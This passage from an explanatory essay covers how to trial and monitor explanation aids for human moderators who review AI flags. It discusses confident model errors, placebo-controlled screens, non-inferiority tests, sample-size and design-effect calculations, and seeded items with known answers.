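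The model was small by current standards, and crowdworkers stood in for moderators. But the method needs human time once per rule instead of once per post, which matters on a large platform. Such rules could also determine which posts get an aid. For example, a Harrowby moderator who has seen the model misread animal idioms could ask for evidence whenever a flagged post contains "sheep".

### Mistakes the machine is sure about

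Selecting items by the model's confidence can miss errors the model makes with high confidence. On the Reddit comments, Lai and colleagues found that only 58% of the comments the model reported were toxic, even when its estimated probability of toxicity had to reach 0.93. Selecting items on which models disagree can likewise miss errors the models share. In EviSearch, 60% of the errors were outside the cells selected for review.

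How much confident errors matter depends on what the selector controls. If it only determines who sees an explanation, a person still judges every item and may catch a confident error unaided, though showing the verdict on supposedly easy items makes that less likely. If the selector determines which items people see, nobody checks a confident error unless a user complains.

The usual reply is to have people check some of the items that the selector would skip. In the earlier example, the classifier decided 9,500 posts without review and got 100 of them wrong. A random check of 95 of those posts would take about 13 minutes at eight seconds each and would find one error on average. The check would correct almost none of the errors, but it would expose a serious rise in the error rate. If a new slang term raised the rate to 5%, the same check would find about five errors.

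Teams can also use human checks to set the initial threshold. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) examines simple rules that release an AI's answer once a second model has given it consistently high scores. The rules either exceeded a 5% limit on errors or automated at most 1.30% of tasks. Cho and Sun instead have experts judge selected outputs before deployment, then use those judgements to choose a threshold that keeps errors among the released answers within the limit. A threshold set on one kind of content may fail on another, as the Reddit comments illustrate, so a team would need to keep checking after launch.

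A team could apply the same principle to explanations by showing them on a random 5% of the items its selector passes over, then comparing reviewers' decisions on those items with decisions on similar items without explanations. In the invented queue, this would add less than a fifth of a second to the average review time per item.

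## Testing a design before use and checking it afterwards

A team that shows explanations on a random 5% of items and compares the decisions is already running a small trial. It needs a larger one before changing every reviewer's screen. If it launches the design and compares this month with last month, it can't separate the design's effect from changes in the posts, the model or the staff.

### Whether an explanation could help at all

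The cheapest first step is a pilot without explanations, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) recommend in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The design team compares reviewers' unaided decisions with the best anyone could do from the same information, which it could estimate roughly by giving experts unlimited time. If reviewers are already close to that best, no explanation of the same information can help much.

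Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from an item and the model's prediction gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. Such an explanation can help people only by drawing their attention to something they would have missed. A highlight on "like sheep" is this kind of explanation, but the news story about the Wool Fair isn't.

Reanalyses of two earlier experiments fit this reasoning. In one, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are poor at this, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information that they weren't already using, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

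*WebXAII* (2025), which describes an open-source tool for running such experiments, repeats earlier advice to define an explanation's purpose before testing it. If the purpose is to save time, the trial must show that decisions get faster without becoming less accurate. If it is to prevent errors, the trial must show that decisions become more accurate and measure how much longer they take.

### Setting up the trial

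Trial participants should be the reviewers who will use the tool, both new and experienced. This is unusual in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI. Of these, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI.

The team should draw test items at random from its own queue, so that the base rate and the machine's error rate are realistic. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people first watched an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay for its help. Reviewers who use an unusually reliable machine in a trial may likewise trust it more than they would at work.

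Experts should set the reference answers without seeing the machine's output, since otherwise they could be persuaded to record a machine error as correct. Disputed items should stay in the trial because reviewers will face them in practice, but their results should be reported separately.

Four screens are enough to separate the main effects:

| Screen | Shown with the Harrowby post | What it measures |
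|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing extra | Unaided speed and accuracy |
| Score | 0.62 | Compared with no aid, the effect of the machine's estimate |
| New explanation | 0.62 and the rationale about comparing residents with animals | Compared with the score, the effect of adding an explanation |
| Placebo | 0.62 and "Our system flagged this post because it may break the policy" | Compared with the new explanation, the effect of its content |

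Many studies don't include a condition where participants see only the AI's score, without an explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for human participants, acknowledges that comparing people who see an explanation with people who get no AI help measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

The placebo matters because people respond to explanations that tell them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, gave people learning chess either useful explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn") or placebos ("This move is the most advantageous"). The placebos satisfied learners about as much but improved their play less. In the hotel-review data, highlights on random words raised accuracy by 7 points, while real highlights raised it by 10. Without testing random highlights,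 a team would have credited all 10 points to the content of the real ones.

The new explanations should come from the model the team will deploy, mistakes included. Technical measures of their quality cannot replace testing them with people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correctly explanations described an AI's behaviour and tested how well 200 people could predict its decisions. Correctness affected their predictions, but not at every level tested.

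Each reviewer should use all four screens in a random order, with each screen appearing equally often in each position. The Snapchat moderators who were slower with tags had all started with them, which illustrates why the order should vary. Calabrese and colleagues also discarded each moderator's first 20 posts on every screen to allow time for adjustment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a longer practice period with feedback before measurement begins.

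Tests should use normal quotas and instructions. One fraud analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was much less stressful than real work, and some analysts apparently checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would on a normal day.

In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people give an answer before they see the AI's advice. This lets researchers see every change of mind, but answering first can itself reduce over-reliance. So a trial should require a first answer only if the finished tool will require one too.

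For every decision, the team should record the screen shown, the time taken, the reviewer's answer, the reference answer and the machine's answer. It can then report misses and wrongful removals separately, and split both by whether the machine was right. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong flags unaided and 45% with the explanation, over-reliance accounts for only the extra 15 points, because reviewers would have made the other mistakes anyway.

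A written plan should name the main comparison in advance. The report should then describe the reviewers and the procedure. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, found that these details were often missing or unclear.

### Why "no significant loss" is weak evidence

Suppose reviewers get 85% of 400 items right without an aid and 81% of another 400 right with it. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the best estimate is still a loss of four percentage points. A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no difference. Small trials often have too little data to do that, so the smaller the trial, the easier it is to find "no significant loss" even when the aid makes reviewers less accurate.

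*HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested an interface that disguises hateful wording to protect moderators. It found no significant difference in accuracy, although reviewing took longer with two versions of the interface. For a tool meant to reduce distress, it would be more useful to know the largest loss of accuracy consistent with the data.

A non-inferiority test checks whether a design keeps any loss of accuracy acceptably small. The team sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and then approves the design only if the data rule out a loss that large. The margin can be based on costs. If reviewer time costs $18 an hour and each error does $1 of harm, a two-point loss of accuracy would cancel a saving of four seconds per item, so the margin for an aid that saves four seconds should be no more than two points.

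The team then calculates the range of plausible differences. For a one-sided 5% test, this is the 90% confidence interval, and its lower end must be above −2 points. With 3,940 decisions on each screen and 85% accuracy without the aid, the results might be:

| Accuracy with the aid | Estimated change | Lower end of the range | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.6% | −0.4 points | −1.7 points | Yes |
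| 84.0% | −1.0 point | −2.3 points | No |

Neither difference is statistically significant in the ordinary sense, but only the 84.6% result supports a launch.

Sekwenz and colleagues planned a stricter version of this test, an equivalence test, to compare showing one suggested law with showing arguments about several. Such a test has to rule out a large difference in either direction, and they set the limit at five points. When the AI was right, there was a 4.7-point loss with the arguments. Their figures give a 90% range from a loss of about 11.6 points to a gain of 2.2, so the data don't rule out a loss more than twice the limit.

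Another method estimates the probability that an effect is negligible. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) counted a change of up to about five points as negligible and required a 95% probability that the effect was that small. In one experiment, they compared the barest screen with the fullest, which included a written explanation, and found a probability of 35%. The accuracy result was therefore inconclusive and does not show that the fuller screen had no effect. The "readers" were language models, so the experiment did not measure how long people would take.

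### How many decisions to collect

If the two screens are equally accurate, the number of decisions needed on each is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *δ*²

where *p* is the accuracy and *δ* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which gives a design that is exactly two points worse a 1-in-20 chance of passing. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which gives an equally accurate design a four-in-five chance of passing. With *p* = 0.85 and *δ* = 0.02, the formula gives 0.255 × 6.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,940 decisions per screen.

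The number of decisions a trial needs depends heavily on the true difference between the designs. If the new design is one point worse, the trial needs about four times as many decisions to show that the loss is under two points. If it is one point better, about 1,750 decisions are enough.

The margin matters just as much. A test would need about 35,000 decisions per screen to use the 0.67-point margin that would fit the time saved by Snapchat's tags, but the moderators made 20,000.

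Researchers often plan for much larger effects. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that about 53 people per condition would be enough to detect a "medium" effect. If 53 people per screen made one decision each, at 85% accuracy, the test could rule out only accuracy losses of about 17 percentage points or more.

All these figures treat each decision as independent evidence. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike, because some reviewers are more accurate than others. If each reviewer uses only one screen, the required number must be multiplied by the design effect:

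design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per reviewer, and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between reviewers. With 200 decisions per reviewer and *ρ* = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98, and the trial needs about 19,600 decisions per screen, from 98 reviewers. With 50 decisions per reviewer, it needs fewer decisions per screen (about 7,800) but more reviewers (156).

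Few teams have that many people, which is another reason for every reviewer to use every screen. Each reviewer's usual accuracy then cancels out of the comparison. What remains is that an aid may help some reviewers more than others. If its effect varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of *τ*, and *k* reviewers take part, then

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*δ*/2.49)² − *τ*²/*k*)

With 25 reviewers and *τ* = 2 points, this comes to about 5,240 decisions per screen, or 210 per reviewer. With *τ* = 4 points, it exceeds 300,000, and the only practical solution is to recruit more reviewers.

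Results for wrong flags alone are less precise. If the machine is wrong on 40% of items, 3,940 decisions include about 1,580 on wrong flags. If reviewers get 60% of those right, the trial can rule out an accuracy loss of about 4.3 percentage points on wrong flags, but not a loss of two points. A team mainly worried about over-reliance should therefore base its sample size on the number of wrong flags.

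At 15 seconds per item, the 5,240 decisions for each screen take about 22 hours and cost $393 in wages at $18 an hour. The wages for all four screens come to about $1,570. The expert reference answers will often cost more.

### Analysing decision times

Most decisions are quick but a few take much longer, so a single delay can distort the mean. If a reviewer makes nine decisions in 10 seconds each and the tenth takes 300 seconds because of a phone call, the mean is 39 seconds and the median is 10. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back gives 14 seconds, which still reflects the long decision but is less affected by it than the mean is.

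Logarithms also let the team express a difference in decision time as a percentage. In the analysis by Sekwenz and colleagues, the arguments added 0.13 to the natural logarithm of decision time, so people took about 14% longer. The team should still report the mean time, because it pays for the long decisions too, but it should first remove periods when the reviewer was away from the screen.

Reviewers differ greatly in speed, as the Snapchat moderators did. If slow reviewers happened to review more of the aided posts, a plain average would make the aid look slower than it is. A mixed-effects model avoids this by giving each reviewer a personal baseline and estimating the aid's effect as the typical change from that baseline. Calabrese and colleagues used such a model and also accounted for post length.

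A fuller model would add a baseline for each post, since some posts are harder than others, and a separate effect of the aid for each reviewer. Without the separate effects for reviewers, the model treats 800 decisions by one person almost as if they came from 800 people, and overstates how certain the result is for other reviewers. A similar model estimates how the aid changes the odds of a correct answer.

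### Evidence from a working review tool

Published trials inside a social platform's live queue are hard to find. The nearest recent equivalent is *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anoki checks AI-generated video adverts. AI models flag possible defects, such as garbled text on a product, and staff accept or reject each flag. Five reviewers checked 120 adverts this way, and two people then reviewed 60 of those adverts with the flags hidden.

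On those 60 adverts, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the flags. The two people without flags marked an average of 26%. One person who reviewed the adverts both ways, two weeks apart, marked 57% with flags and 19% without. A review took a median of 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without.

The flags may have helped people find real defects or persuaded them to accept false ones. The company had no independent reference answers for these adverts, so it can't tell which from its data. On 120 other scenes, labelled by people who hadn't seen the AI's output, only 46% of the product flags were correct, yet reviewers in the main round accepted 75%.

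This looks like over-reliance, but the main round may also have had more defective scenes. The AI flagged 70% of the scenes in that round, against 47% of the labelled scenes. If its detection and false-alarm rates were the same in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the main round were defective and 84% of the flags were right. Accepting 75% of the flags would then mean accepting slightly too few. Independent labels for a sample of scenes from the main round would have shown which explanation was right.

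### Signs that a design is failing

After launch, a rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that reviewers have become careless or that the model has improved. More specific measures help:

| Problem | What appears in the records | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers follow the machine | They accept more of the flags known to be wrong | The newer wrong flags are harder to spot |
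| A verdict replaces reading | Decisions get faster only on screens with a verdict | Those screens now have easier items |
| Reviewers ignore the explanation | Fewer of them open it, or it no longer affects their decision time | They have learned the policy |
| The benefit fades with practice | Accuracy with and without the aid converges | Unaided accuracy has risen |

Practice should make reviewers faster whether or not the screen shows the machine's verdict. If their time falls from 15 seconds to 10 with a verdict but stays at 15 without one, they may be deciding from the verdict alone. Reviewers who read the post should usually take longer when it conflicts with the verdict, so equally fast decisions on right and wrong flags are another warning sign.

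An explanation that reviewers don't open does little harm, and the team may be able to remove it. One of the fraud analysts described giving up on explanations that made no sense and getting much faster as a result. A fading benefit, like that of quotations in the DeepMind study, is also a good sign if it fades because reviewers have become better at working without help.

### Seeded items

Most of these checks need items with known answers. The team can mix such items into the normal queue without identifying them, which is called seeding. Experts should choose the items from recent posts and agree on the answers without seeing the machine's output. The reviewer then sees each item with the machine's real output, and the reviewer's decision on it does not affect any user.

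About half of the seeded items should have wrong flags and half correct ones. If all the flags were wrong, a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. A few posts that the machine cleared are also worth including. At Anoki, a rule that skipped the question about an advert's script whenever the AI found no problem would have skipped that question in 60 of the 88 reviews where people did find a problem.

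Suppose 20 reviewers each decide 700 items in an eight-hour day and 2% of the items are seeded. Each reviewer sees 14 seeded items a day, seven of them wrongly flagged. Over 20 working days, the team makes 2,800 decisions on the same 140 wrongly flagged posts.

All 20 reviewers see the same posts, so one confusing post can mislead many of them, and the design effect applies here too. The design effect is 2.9 if *ρ* = 0.1 for decisions on the same post. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong flags, the monthly figure has a margin of error of about three points, so a rise to 35% the next month would be statistically significant. The margin for a single reviewer is about eight points, which is too wide for ranking staff.

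Seeding takes 2% of the reviewers' time, or $58 a day at $18 an hour. If the machine is wrong on 40% of items, experts must label about 18 posts a day to find seven wrong flags. With three experts, two minutes per post and $30 an hour, their labeling adds $54 a day. The total is about 4% of the reviewers' wages. Reviewers also see a greater number of distressing posts, and the team has to retire seeded items whenever a policy change alters the correct answer.

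### Periodic review without the aid

Seeded items alone can show that accuracy has changed, but not whether the aid still helps. To test that, the team could hide the aid on a random half of the seeded decisions for one month each quarter, which would give it 2,800 decisions with the aid and 2,800 without. Some reviewers would see a given post with the aid and others would see it without, so the post's difficulty would largely cancel out. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points, or more if the aid's effect varies between reviewers.

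The team should also hide the aid on about 5% of ordinary items, so that reviewers can't identify the seeded items by its absence. If the aid raises accuracy by five percentage points, hiding it on 700 ordinary items a day causes about 35 extra errors, or $35 of harm at $1 each. The screen should state that the aid is switched off, because reviewers may take a missing highlight as a sign that the post is harmless.

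Mixing unaided items into normal work is also safer than removing the aid for a full day, because reviewers may lose attention during a long unaided session, which would make the aid look better than it is. When the Anoki reviewer who saw the adverts both with and without flags worked without them, the median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 adverts to 1.5 over the last 20, and the share of scenes marked as wrong fell from 25% to 12%. With flags, that share had stayed between 50% and 61%. These figures come from only one person. A long unaided session is still useful for finding out how reviewers would cope if the system went down.
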